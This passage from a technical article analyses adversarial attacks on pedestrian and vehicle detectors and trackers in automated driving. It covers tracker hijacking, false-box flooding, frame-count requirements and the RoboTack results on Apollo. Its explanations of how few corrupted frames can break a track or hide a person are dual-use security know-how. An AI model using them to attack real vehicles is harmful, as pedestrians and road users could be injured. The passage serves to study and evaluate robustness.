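| Car from behind | 1.8 × 1.5 m | 60 × 50 pixels | 15 pixels |

At this distance, one pixel corresponds to 3 centimetres, so the adult's box can move sideways by about 12 centimetres and the car's by 45. The limits for vertical shifts differ much less, because the adult and the car have similar heights in the image.

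Moving a narrow box sideways by a given number of pixels lowers its IoU more than moving a wide box does, but this only puts pedestrians at a disadvantage if attacks move both kinds of box by a similar number of pixels. Many detectors calculate a box's position as an offset from a reference box, expressed as a fraction of the reference box's width. If a perturbation changes this fraction equally for a pedestrian and a car, the pedestrian's box moves fewer pixels and both boxes lose the same IoU. To show whether pedestrians are at a disadvantage, researchers would have to publish the shifts for each class, in pixels and as a share of box width.

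Narrow boxes also matter less when an attack removes the box. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, YOLO11s failed on 78% of the original photographs, and in nearly all of these failures it returned no usable box. The smaller version of Grounding DINO failed on 62% of the Waymo images, but it returned no box on only 9% of the images. In its other failures, it drew a box around the patch or elsewhere, away from the person.

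Liang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box. When they raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rose from 20% to 96%, because it always returned a box but rarely an exact one. PaliGemma 2 usually returned no box when it failed, and its failure rate rose only from 55% to 69%. Small shifts in the box are therefore a larger concern for systems that keep returning one under attack. These tests covered only people, so they don't show whether cars would have been detected more reliably.

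### Pose, occlusion and clothing

A person's outline changes with every step, unlike a car's. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how pose affects eight detectors on clean images, using a threshold of 0.25. The average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for pedestrians whose legs were straight and close together than for those whose legs were apart or bent. It was also higher for pedestrians seen from the side, by 3.0 points compared with those facing the camera and 6.3 points compared with those facing away. This matters because people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side.

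Occlusion had a stronger effect. Miss rates averaged 21.1 points higher when a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. Lower-body occlusion is typical when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, which hides the legs but leaves the head and shoulders visible. The effect varied greatly between detectors. When the left knee was hidden, the miss rate was about 34 points higher for the large version of YOLOv12 and 7 points higher for Cascade R-CNN.

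Small boxes do not explain these gaps. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, every pose difference kept its direction and the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. They did not attack the images, but a pose that leads to more misses probably also lowers the scores of many people who are still detected, leaving less margin against an attack.

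Detectors don't always lose more accuracy on objects that were already hard to detect in clean images when the image changes. Pathak and colleagues found that overlap between objects had hardly any effect on the share of accuracy that detectors lost to pixelation. Partly hidden pedestrians could therefore be harder to detect without being much more sensitive to perturbations. Pixelation isn't an attack, so whether this holds for adversarial perturbations remains an open question.

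Changes in the body's shape also make attacks with printed patterns harder. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, designed a pattern that accounts for how cloth bends as the wearer moves. They report that the best earlier physical attack on a person detector succeeded only 18% of the time.

Distance makes this even harder because a person has little surface for a pattern. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a printed patch 24 centimetres square was more effective when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera. With the focal length assumed above, that patch would be 160 pixels across at 1.5 metres but 8 at 30 metres, too few to show much of its detail.

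Distance can also make a pedestrian harder to detect. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested attacks on roadside pedestrian cameras. Under attack, detection became less reliable as a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away, and in poor lighting it failed at shorter distances. The paper attributes the decline to the person filling fewer pixels and giving a weaker signal.

An attacker has much more room on a vehicle. The back of the car in the example measures 2.7 square metres, over three times the area of the adult's box and more than forty times that of the 24-centimetre patch. Its panels also don't fold, so a pattern's appearance changes only with the camera's position and the light. This fits Lian and colleagues' explanation for the larger losses among vehicles in their simulator, but no one has yet measured the effect of a rigid surface on its own.

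Soft clothing may make pedestrians harder to hide than vehicles with a printed pattern, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who can alter the camera stream directly. Pedestrians' low confidence scores and small bounding boxes make them easier to hide with this kind of digital perturbation.

### Crowds and duplicate removal

Pedestrians often walk close together, so non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, can remove the box of a real person. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, by the formula above, two equal boxes count as duplicates if they are offset by less than a third of their width. For two adults at the same distance, that is about 17 centimetres, so the detector may keep only one box for a couple crossing the road side by side. For two cars it is 60 centimetres, much less than the spacing of cars in neighbouring lanes, though cars queuing one behind another can still overlap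 heavily in the image.

An attack could move one person's box towards a neighbour so that duplicate removal (non-maximum suppression) deletes the neighbour's correct box. But Xu and colleagues point out that when an attack suppresses the best box around a person, an overlapping candidate may survive in its place. The attacker therefore has to suppress all such candidates. Larger objects often have more of them, which might protect cars, but this is an inference. Detectors that don't use non-maximum suppression would show neither effect.

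The evidence on crowding comes mainly from studies of ordinary image degradation. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors were very robust to pixelation when an image contained one or two objects. Robustness fell with more than three objects and levelled off at around ten. Overlap made almost no difference, so the number of objects seems to matter more. But images with many objects may also contain smaller ones, which could explain part of the decline. Crowding may put pedestrians at a disadvantage, but these results don't separate pedestrians from vehicles.

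### Training data

Person was the most robust class in Teli and Oh's tests and also had the most training images, so the amount of data could explain its robustness. But Pathak and colleagues found that, across COCO's classes, robustness to pixelation had a correlation of only about 0.02 with how often a class appears, compared with 0.52 for object size. They tested GLIP, which was trained on a broad mix of data, so a class's frequency in COCO may differ from its frequency in training. They also measured robustness to pixelation rather than to an adversarial attack.

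The variety of training images may matter more than their number, especially for people, who vary more in pose and clothing than cars do in shape. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested the small YOLOv12 before and after further training on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in city streets. At a threshold of 0.25, the difference in miss rate between pedestrians with a hidden left ankle and those with a visible one fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But the difference between pedestrians seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%.

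Training data could also affect robustness through the gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms and vulnerability differed strikingly between the images a network had trained on and new ones. They suggest that networks may behave more as they did before training when given new images. A class whose training images closely resemble the road scenes in a test might therefore keep more of its robustness. This could favour either class, and no one has tested it by comparing pedestrians with vehicles.

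### Which pedestrians detectors miss without an attack

Miss rates can differ as much among pedestrians as between pedestrians and cars. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that detectors performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled the apparent age of 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images and tested eight detectors. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Even Faster R-CNN, which missed only 5% of the adults, missed 26% of the children.

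Darkness made both adults and children harder to detect. The average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The figures for children are less certain because the data contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

Differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller. Across all the images, the detectors missed women 1.2 percentage points more often than men, and light-skinned pedestrians 0.4 points more often than dark-skinned ones. Neither average difference was statistically significant. But at night, the gap between women and men widened to 3.4 points and was significant for six of the eight detectors.

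Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children's bounding boxes are smaller. This is plausible, since the undetected pedestrians tended to have small boxes, but the study didn't compare children and adults of the same height in the image. Children may also be rarer in the training data or differ from adults in proportions and posture.

None of these tests involved an attack, but they suggest that a single robustness score for pedestrians could mask large differences. A child at night is more likely to go undetected even on a clean image, and a child the detector does find may score only just above the threshold. If so, a perturbation too weak to hide an adult in daylight could still hide that child.

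### Comparing pedestrians and cars of the same size

An adult 17 metres away covers about the same area in the image as the back of a car 30 metres away. Comparing them at these distances would largely remove the effect of size, and a patch of fixed size in the image would cover a similar share of each box. But the adult's box would still be only half as wide as the car's, so a sideways shift of 7 pixels would reduce its IoU to 0.6, compared with 15 pixels for the car. Matching the widths instead would remove this difference, but the adult would have to be about 8 metres away and would cover four times the car's area.

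If pedestrians and vehicles were compared at the same size, the effects of pose and occlusion should remain, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues still found them among large pedestrians. The difference between cloth and bodywork should also still matter for printed patterns. Crowding and training data would still have an effect too, although researchers could reduce the influence of crowding by choosing scenes with similar numbers of neighbours. It is harder to predict whether children would still fare worse than adults, because none of these studies matched the two groups for size.

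The match would remove only part of the difference in margin. It would help a pedestrian whose score is low because of distance, but not one whose score is low because of darkness or a side-on pose. Matching the clean scores as well would remove the rest. For whole-image perturbations, any remaining gap between pedestrians and vehicles in the pixel change needed to hide them would then come mainly from how strongly the detector's score responds to changes in the pixels.

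## How consecutive frames decide whether a detection is believed

A camera running at 30 frames a second gives the detector a new chance to find a pedestrian every 33 milliseconds, so a miss in one frame rarely matters. The tracker bridges short gaps and filters out objects that appear only for a moment. To change how the car drives, a perturbation has to cause errors that last for many frames or corrupt an object's track.

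### Predicting, matching and correcting

Many trackers follow the design of SORT (*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016). For each object, SORT stores the bounding box's centre, area and ratio of width to height, and how fast the centre and area are changing.

In each new frame, SORT predicts where each track's box should be, assuming constant velocity. It calculates the IoU between each predicted box and each new detection, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair tracks with detections so that the total IoU is as high as possible. Suppose track A has an IoU of 0.6 with detection 1 and 0.5 with detection 2, while track B has 0.5 and 0.1. The algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.0. Taking the best single pair first would match A with 1 and B with 2, for a total of 0.7. SORT rejects any pair whose IoU is below a set minimum.

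A Kalman filter then corrects each matched track. For a single coordinate, such as the horizontal position of the box's centre, the update is

x_new = x_pred + K (z − x_pred), where K = P / (P + V)

Here x_pred is the predicted position and z the detected one. P is the variance of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the variance of the detector's measurements. The gain K lies between 0 and 1. When the detector is precise, V is small and the track moves almost all the way to the new detection, whereas a noisy detector leaves the track close to its prediction. The full filter uses matrices to update all the stored quantities at once in the same way.

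A stationary car has a box 60 pixels wide, centred on pixel 500. If the prediction's variance is three times the detector's, K is 0.75. If the detector then mistakenly centres the box on pixel 516, the tracker moves its estimate of the car's position to 500 + 0.75 × 16 = 512. The 16-pixel gap also changes the estimated velocity, through a second gain. If that gain is 0.5, the stationary car's track acquires a velocity of 8 pixels per frame.

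When the detector finds nothing, SORT keeps moving the box at its last estimated velocity. After two missed frames, the car's track would have drifted to 528, and the prediction for the third frame would be 536. If the detector then finds the car at 500 again, the IoU with the prediction is only 0.25. A tracker that requires 0.3 would reject the match and treat the car as a new object. Without the misplaced box, the track would have stayed at 500 and matched immediately, so one wrong box can do more damage than several missing ones.

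### Starting and dropping tracks

A detection that matches no existing track may be a new road user or a false alarm, so most trackers wait for it to reappear. They accept a new track only after H frames with a matching detection, and delete an existing one after R frames without a match.

Published values of R vary widely. Bewley and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments, partly because they considered constant velocity "a poor predictor of the true dynamics". Deep SORT, a successor described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017), requires a match in each of a track's first three frames, then keeps the track through up to 30 missed frames. Tracking tools from the computer-vision company Roboflow also keep lost tracks for 30 frames by default. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019),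 a study of attacks on trackers, cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second. Jia and colleagues add that real driving systems usually use smaller values, and they also tested H = 2 and R = 5.

In the open-source driving software Autoware, the *multi object tracker* needs three measurements before it counts a pedestrian or bicycle track as confident, and by default it doesn't publish tentative tracks. The *radar object tracker* also needs three measurements, and keeps a track for one second. The time a given number of frames covers depends on the frame rate. For example, 30 missed frames last one second at 30 frames a second but three seconds at 10.

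With H = 6 and R = 60, the tracker accepts a false object once it has persisted for 0.2 seconds, but drops a real object only after it has been missing for 2 seconds. This makes sense for safety, since losing track of a pedestrian is usually worse than briefly tracking a shadow. It also means that an attacker needs far fewer frames to make the car brake for a nonexistent object than to make it lose track of a person.

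The asymmetry only protects road users who already have a track. A pedestrian who has just stepped into view still needs H detections, and Deep SORT deletes a new track after a single miss in its first three frames. If the detector finds the pedestrian in half of all frames, independently from frame to frame, the average wait for three detections in a row is 14 frames. Intermittent misses are therefore enough to hide someone who is not yet tracked.

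Some trackers relax the rule for new objects. MathWorks' *multiobjecttracker system object*, part of a toolbox for developing driving software, can confirm a track immediately if the detection has a known class. This removes the delay for a real pedestrian, but it also confirms a false one that appears in only a single frame.

A large R also lets a track without detections drift away from the object, and stray detections can keep a false track going. Wojke and colleagues ran SORT and Deep SORT on the same detections from MOT16, a benchmark of pedestrian videos. Deep SORT, which also compares the appearance of objects, cut the number of missed people from 63,245 to 56,668 and identity changes within tracks from 1,423 to 781. But false positives rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues found that most of them came from sporadic detections on static scenery, which Deep SORT joined into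 stable tracks because it keeps unmatched tracks for a long time.

### How likely a long run of misses is

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The probability that it hides them in all of n given frames is pⁿ:

| Misses per frame (p) | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 60 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 18% | 3% | less than 0.001% |
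| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 82% | 30% |

An attack with a 71% success rate would rarely hide a person for all of ten given frames. Jia and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that attacks on detection alone need a success rate of at least 98% to erase a tracked object when R is 60. They base this figure on 59 successes in 60 frames, but the one remaining detection would preserve the track. If misses were independent, the attack would need a success rate of almost 99% for an even chance of hiding the object in all 60 frames.

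These figures apply to one particular run of frames, and a longer attack has more chances to cause a run of misses. With p = 0.71, the probability of at least one run of ten misses in 100 frames is about 62%. Whether such a run is dangerous depends on how far away the object is, because the car has time to recover from one at 80 metres but perhaps not at 15.

The assumption that misses are independent is also wrong, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same distance and angle. Whatever made the detector fail in one frame is usually still present in the next. In *PerceMon*, a paper describing a tool for monitoring perception systems, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) note that detectors frequently miss objects in consecutive frames. Jha and colleagues measured how long these runs of misses last in Apollo's detector.

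Suppose a printed pattern hides a person in 98% of frames during one half of an approach, when the viewing angle suits it, and in 44% during the other half, for an average of 71%. The probability that the detector misses the person in all of ten given frames is 82% in the first half and 0.03% in the second. The average of these is about 41%, whereas a constant 71% chance of a miss in every frame would give about 3%. A success rate pooled over all distances and angles can therefore greatly understate the risk of a long gap.

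Tests of Apollo without any attack show the same clustering. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) repeatedly altered simulated traffic scenes to expose errors, a method called fuzzing. They ran Apollo 7.0 in 300 of these scenes for five seconds each, or about 50 frames. With camera and LiDAR combined, Apollo detected pedestrians in 30% of frames in the median run, compared with 80% for cars. In many runs, it detected no pedestrians at all. If each frame were independent and Apollo had a 30% chance of detecting a pedestrian in each, it would miss the same person in all 50 frames about once in 56 million runs. Evidently, some pedestrians were hard to detect throughout a run, while others were much easier.

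The search favoured scenes that activated new parts of Apollo's neural networks, so these rates don't represent ordinary traffic. But they show that an average detection rate is a poor measure of how long a particular pedestrian remains undetected.

### Misleading a track in two or three frames

Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack does not need a long run of misses because it exploits the tracker's error correction. It makes the detector report the target slightly out of place for a few frames. The tracker matches the displaced box to the existing track and gives the track a false velocity, as in the example of the stationary car. When the attack stops, the real object may be too far from the track to match it. The false track then continues for up to R frames, and the real object has no track until the detector has found it H times.

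They tested this on 20 video clips from BDD100K, using the YOLOv3 detector. In ten clips, they tried to make a parked vehicle appear to move into the road, and in the other ten, they tried to make a vehicle ahead appear to leave the road. They digitally altered a small area on the back of the vehicle in the recorded frames. They counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the target to any existing track after the attack stopped.

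The attack needed two to three frames on average, and with three consecutive frames it succeeded almost every time. An attack that only hid the target succeeded in at most about 25% of cases unless it lasted R frames. Shorter hiding attacks sometimes worked because the vehicle changed direction relative to the camera while hidden, so its old track no longer matched when it reappeared.

The result depended partly on V, the filter's assumed level of detector noise. Over the range Jia and colleagues consider normal, the attack needed two to three frames on average. At two settings within that range, a single frame was enough in 50% and 30% of cases. Making parked vehicles appear to move into the road took fewer frames than making vehicles appear to move out of it. Seen from a passing car, a parked vehicle drifts towards the edge of the picture, so a false movement towards the centre conflicts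 more with its true motion.

The comparison shows that the number of frames an attack needs depends heavily on the kind of error it causes. It doesn't establish that three frames are enough to cause a crash, because Jia and colleagues measured whether the match failed in recorded video, without any braking or steering. With H = 6, the real vehicle has no track for 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels under 3 metres. The false track can last ten times as long, so an unneeded stop seems more likely than a collision with the vehicle ahead. A system that also tracks objects with LiDAR might be unaffected by either error. All the targets were vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attack on a pedestrian's track would need more frames or fewer.

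### Flooding the tracker with false boxes

Wu and colleagues tested whether ordinary tracking methods cancel out the errors of a perturbed detector. They combined YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT) and ran them on simulated drives through seven CARLA maps. Their attack mostly filled the image with false boxes and did not aim to hide particular road users. It changed each pixel value by at most 8, updating the perturbation once per frame for 300 frames.

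The trackers were scored with HOTA, the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy. Detection accuracy falls with every missed or false object, and association accuracy measures how consistently a track stays with the same object. With YOLOv3, the four trackers scored between 53% and 56% on clean images and between 15% and 17% under attack. With YOLOv4, the attack lowered their scores to between 25% and 27%.

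The four trackers scored within about two points of each other for each detector, while changing the detector changed the score by about ten. Better tracking did little to compensate for a perturbed detector. Bewley and colleagues had found that tracking depended on the detector in a similar way without an attack. When they replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural network, SORT's tracking accuracy, a different measure, rose from 15.1 to 34.0.

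That other measure, MOTA, is 100% minus the ratio of all errors (misses, false positives and identity changes) to real objects. It fell as low as −773% under the attack by Wu and colleagues, or almost nine errors for every real object. The false boxes evidently persisted long enough to satisfy the rule for new tracks. They were rare in the first frames, when tracking was hardly affected, and multiplied as the perturbation built up.

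A tracker can get a low score of this kind without losing any real road users. If it follows ten real objects perfectly and adds 40 false ones, its detection accuracy is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and its HOTA is √0.2, about 45%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unneeded braking and general confusion than of the car failing to see pedestrians, and Wu and colleagues don't report results by class.

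Some newer trackers combine detection and matching by carrying a learned description of each object, called a query, from one frame to the next. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports attacks that lowered the HOTA of such trackers by up to about 30 points and increased identity changes more than tenfold. These trackers have a fixed number of queries, so flooding them with false objects can use up the queries that real objects need and hide people. The trackers' built-in memory also prolonged the effects of the attacks.

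### Two failures without an attacker

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and that the software tracked her until the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and every time it changed her class, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path.

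| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
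| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Her positions over several seconds would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. But each time the software changed her class, it calculated her path from only her current position and a typical goal for the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and treated an object classed as "other" as static.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

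Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In a simulation of the crash, the revised version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This doesn't isolate the effect of the tracking history, because the new version also identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Still, the crash shows that persistent detection is not enough if the system discards the object's earlier positions. A perturbation that changed an object's class from frame to frame without hiding it could have a similar effect on software with the same flaw.

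In one of the crashes that Pham and colleagues produced with Apollo, the system detected a pedestrian and planned a path around them, then lost them for a few frames and planned a new path that didn't account for them. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before the collision, too late for braking to prevent it.

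A gap of a few frames was harmful here because it coincided with a planning decision. A tracker that kept passing on the pedestrian's predicted position for one or two seconds might have prevented the new path. The value of R alone doesn't determine whether the planner receives that position, since a tracker can keep an unmatched track in memory without passing it on.

Such outcomes were uncommon even in scenes chosen for their difficulty. Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 scenes, selected the most dangerous ones for longer simulations, and found 11 bad outcomes, eight of them collisions. A chain of failures in several parts of the software caused most of them. In one case, the car hit a deer that Apollo never detected, but it would not have hit a pedestrian of normal height in the same place.

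### What differs between pedestrians and vehicles

Narrow boxes tolerate less prediction error than wide ones. The IoU falls below 0.3 once a box has moved sideways by about 54% of its width, according to the formula given earlier. That is 27 centimetres for an adult and 97 centimetres for a car seen from behind.

Pedestrians can also use up this margin faster than cars. Suppose the detector loses a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 metres a second, and the pedestrian stops abruptly. The track continues at walking speed and reaches the 27-centimetre limit for a match after 0.19 seconds, or about six frames at 30 frames a second. A crossing car shows its side, so its box is about 4.5 metres long and the tolerance is 2.4 metres. If the car brakes hard at 5 metres per second squared while undetected, its track takes about one second, or 30 frames, to be that far off.

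Camera movement adds to the problem because SORT doesn't correct for it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and 10 frames a second, everything in the image shifts by about 17 pixels between frames when the car carrying the camera turns at 10 degrees a second. The filter's velocity estimate for each object comes to include a steady shift, but a sudden change in the turn can break the match if it puts the adult more than 9 pixels from the predicted position, or the car seen from behind more than 32.

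These examples apply to trackers that match boxes by overlap in the image. Deep SORT instead accepts detections within a distance that grows with the uncertainty of its prediction, so its search area widens while an object goes undetected. It also compares appearance, using a network trained on more than a million images of 1,261 pedestrians, which helps it recognise a person who reappears. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* uses different matching limits and motion models for each class. These choices could remove much of the disadvantage for pedestrians, or overcompensate for it.

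Starting a track can also take longer for pedestrians. The median detection rates in the Apollo tests were 30% for pedestrians and 80% for cars. If frames are again assumed to be independent, a tracker that requires three detections in a row would need an average of 51 frames to accept a pedestrian and 5 to accept a car, or about five seconds and half a second at 10 frames a second. If the three detections did not have to be consecutive, the averages would be 10 and 4 frames. These are not predictions for Apollo, because the rates describe its final output, but they show that requiring consecutive detections to prevent false alarms delays the less reliably detected class far more. An attack that lowered both detection rates would lengthen the wait for both classes.

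Trackers can also confuse pedestrians who are close together. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed how similar two neighbouring pedestrians appeared to the tracker, which then failed to follow them correctly. Swapping their tracks may hardly matter if both are walking the same way, but if one is waiting at the kerb while the other steps into the road, the tracker assigns each the other's velocity for a few frames.

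A person with a bicycle is also easier to misclassify than most cars, as happened in Tempe. Autoware runs its pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel on such objects, so a track can switch between the two classes without restarting.

This suggests that a pedestrian's track is usually slower to start and easier to break than a car's. But nobody has yet measured the difference by running the same tracker with the same perturbation on both classes. Jia and colleagues attacked only vehicles, while Bewley and colleagues and Wojke and colleagues tested their trackers on pedestrians without an attack.

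## A simulated driving system under attack: 14 frames for pedestrians, 48 for vehicles

The figures of 14 and 48 frames come from RoboTack, an attack that Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested on the Apollo driving system in about 2,000 simulated drives. The simulated car braked and steered according to what it perceived, so they could count crashes, which isn't possible with recorded video.

They concluded that Apollo is less robust in detecting pedestrians than vehicles. Pedestrians did fare far worse in the experiment, but they appeared in different traffic situations from the vehicles, and this alone could produce a gap of about the same size.

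### The car, the street and the attack

Jha and colleagues ran Apollo 5.0, with YOLOv3 as the camera detector, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The car had one LiDAR that scanned ten times a second and two cameras that took 15 frames a second, so 14 frames last 0.9 seconds and 48 frames last 3.2 seconds. Apollo can also use radar, but LGSVL couldn't simulate it for Apollo. Metal car bodies reflect radar much more strongly than people do, so adding radar would probably have protected vehicles more than pedestrians.

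The drives took place on a virtual copy of Borregas Avenue in Sunnyvale, California, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The car normally cruised at 45 km/h. There were five scenarios:

- **Slower car ahead.** Another car drives at a steady 25 km/h, starting 60 metres ahead. Without an attack, Apollo speeds up to 40 km/h, catches up, and then follows 20 metres behind.
- **Crossing pedestrian.** A pedestrian crosses the road illegally. Apollo brakes and, if possible, stops more than 10 metres away.
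- **Parked car.** Apollo stays in its lane and drives past.
- **Pedestrian beside the lane.** A pedestrian walks 5 metres towards the car in the parking lane and then stands still. Apollo slows to 35 km/h until it has established that the pedestrian is safe.
- **Mixed traffic.** Apollo follows a car among other vehicles that have random speeds and starting positions.

The attacker controls the camera stream but not the LiDAR. The attacker tries either to make an object vanish or seem to leave the car's lane, so that the car keeps going, or to make an object seem to enter the lane, so that the car brakes.

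Jha and colleagues carried out the attack using methods based on fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt values in running software. They omit the details of the pixel changes for lack of space and don't report how often these changes fooled the detector for each class. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how Apollo reacts to a false detection of a given duration than of how easily a perturbation can cause one.

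### The results behind the headline

The table shows the results for each scenario. The attack software set the start time and duration of the attack, except in the last row, where both were random.

| Scenario | Object seems to | Frames (median) | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | vanish | 14 | 144 | 136 (94.4%) | 119 (82.6%) |
| Slower car ahead | vanish | 48 | 101 | 54 (53.5%) | 32 (31.7%) |
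| Crossing pedestrian | leave the lane | 32 | 138 | 135 (97.8%) | 116 (84.1%) |
| Slower car ahead | leave the lane | 65 | 185 | 69 (37.3%) | 32 (17.3%) |
| Pedestrian beside the lane | enter the lane | 24 | 135 | 106 (78.5%) | not applicable |
| Parked car | enter the lane | 48 | 148 | 140 (94.6%) | not applicable |
| Mixed traffic | any of the three | 15 to 85 (random) | 131 | 3 (2.3%) | 0 |

The figures of 14 frames for pedestrians and 48 for vehicles apply only to attacks that made the object vanish. For attacks that made the object seem to leave the lane, the medians were 32 and 65 frames, so the ratio of vehicle frames to pedestrian frames was 2 instead of 3.4.

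These medians summarize the attack lengths that the software chose, in each run picking the shortest attack that it predicted would succeed. Jha and colleagues didn't measure the minimum length needed by extending an attack frame by frame, with everything else held constant, until the car crashed. The attacks caused a crash in 83% of runs with the pedestrian but only 32% with the slower car. Reaching 83% with the slower car would probably take more than 48 frames, if it is possible at all.

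The paper's headline success rates are 84.1% for pedestrians and 31.7% for vehicles. It presents them as shares of all runs involving each class, but each is the crash rate for only the more successful of two attacks. That attack made the target appear to leave the lane in the pedestrian runs and appear to vanish in the vehicle runs. Across both attacks, 235 of 282 pedestrian runs (83%) and 64 of 286 vehicle runs (22%) ended in crashes, so the headline rates slightly understate the difference between the classes.

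A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 282 pedestrian runs all repeat one situation, and the 286 vehicle runs all repeat another. More runs of the same two situations would make the percentages more precise without showing whether they apply to pedestrians and vehicles in general.

In at least one comparison, the attack worked better with a vehicle than with a pedestrian. When an object seemed to enter the lane, Apollo braked hard in 94.6% of runs with the parked car and 78.5% with the pedestrian. Speed may explain part of the difference. Apollo had already slowed to 35 km/h for the pedestrian, and stopping from that speed takes only about 60% of the distance needed from 45 km/h, so it had less need to brake hard.

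### What counts as a crash

A "crash" in these results doesn't have to involve contact. Jha and colleagues measured safety with a quantity from earlier work on software faults by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*:

safety margin = free distance ahead − stopping distance

The free distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and the stopping distance assumes the hardest braking that is still comfortable. In the 2019 study, a car counted as safe as long as the margin was above zero. For RoboTack, the limit was 4 metres, because the simulator halts when the car gets closer than that to an object. Any run with a smaller margin counted as a crash.

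If comfortable braking means slowing at 3 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 45 km/h needs 26 metres to stop. With a pedestrian 29 metres ahead, the margin is 3 metres and the run counts as a crash, even though the car would stop 16 metres short of the pedestrian if it braked twice as hard.

The car attempted emergency braking in every run that counted as a crash, so some might have ended without contact. Jha and colleagues don't give impact speeds or say how many of the 299 crashes would have injured anyone. The percentages are best read as the share of runs in which the car came dangerously close.

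The limit may also reflect different levels of danger in the two scenarios. The 2019 study defined the free distance as the current distance to the nearest object. If the later experiment did the same, it ignored that a car ahead keeps moving away. A 4-metre margin would then be less dangerous behind a moving car than in front of a person standing in the road.

### Results with random timing

Jha and colleagues repeated the attacks in the same scenarios, but started each one at a random moment and continued it for a random number of frames from 15 to 85.

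| Object seems to | Road user | Crashes, chosen timing | Crashes, random timing | Emergency braking, chosen timing | Emergency braking, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanish | pedestrian | 82.6% | 10.4% | 94.4% | 39.4% |
| vanish | vehicle | 31.7% | 4.4% | 53.5% | 11.6% |
| leave the lane | pedestrian | 84.1% | 3.5% | 97.8% | 6.6% |
| leave the lane | vehicle | 17.3% | 2.8% | 37.3% | 7.3% |
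| enter the lane | pedestrian | not applicable | not applicable | 78.5% | 48.1% |
| enter the lane | vehicle | not applicable | not applicable | 94.6% | 50.0% |

With random timing, the difference between pedestrians and vehicles almost disappeared for objects that seemed to leave or enter the lane. For vanishing objects, the gap in crash rates shrank from 51 percentage points to 6. Pedestrian runs were still more than twice as likely to end in a crash, but the random-timing rates are based on only 29 crashes in total. If each attack had about as many runs as in the first table, the 6-point gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

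The gap in emergency braking for vanishing objects, 39.4% against 11.6%, is too large for that. It shows that pedestrians were worse off in at least one comparison even when the attack wasn't timed for them. But the comparison is between a person crossing the road and a car driving ahead.

The random attacks lasted about 50 frames on average, more than three times the median of 14 for well-timed attacks on the pedestrian, but caused far fewer crashes. Frame counts are therefore meaningful only if we also know when the frames occur. A detector that never loses a pedestrian for more than 13 frames isn't necessarily safe, and losing a distant pedestrian for 50 frames may cause no harm.

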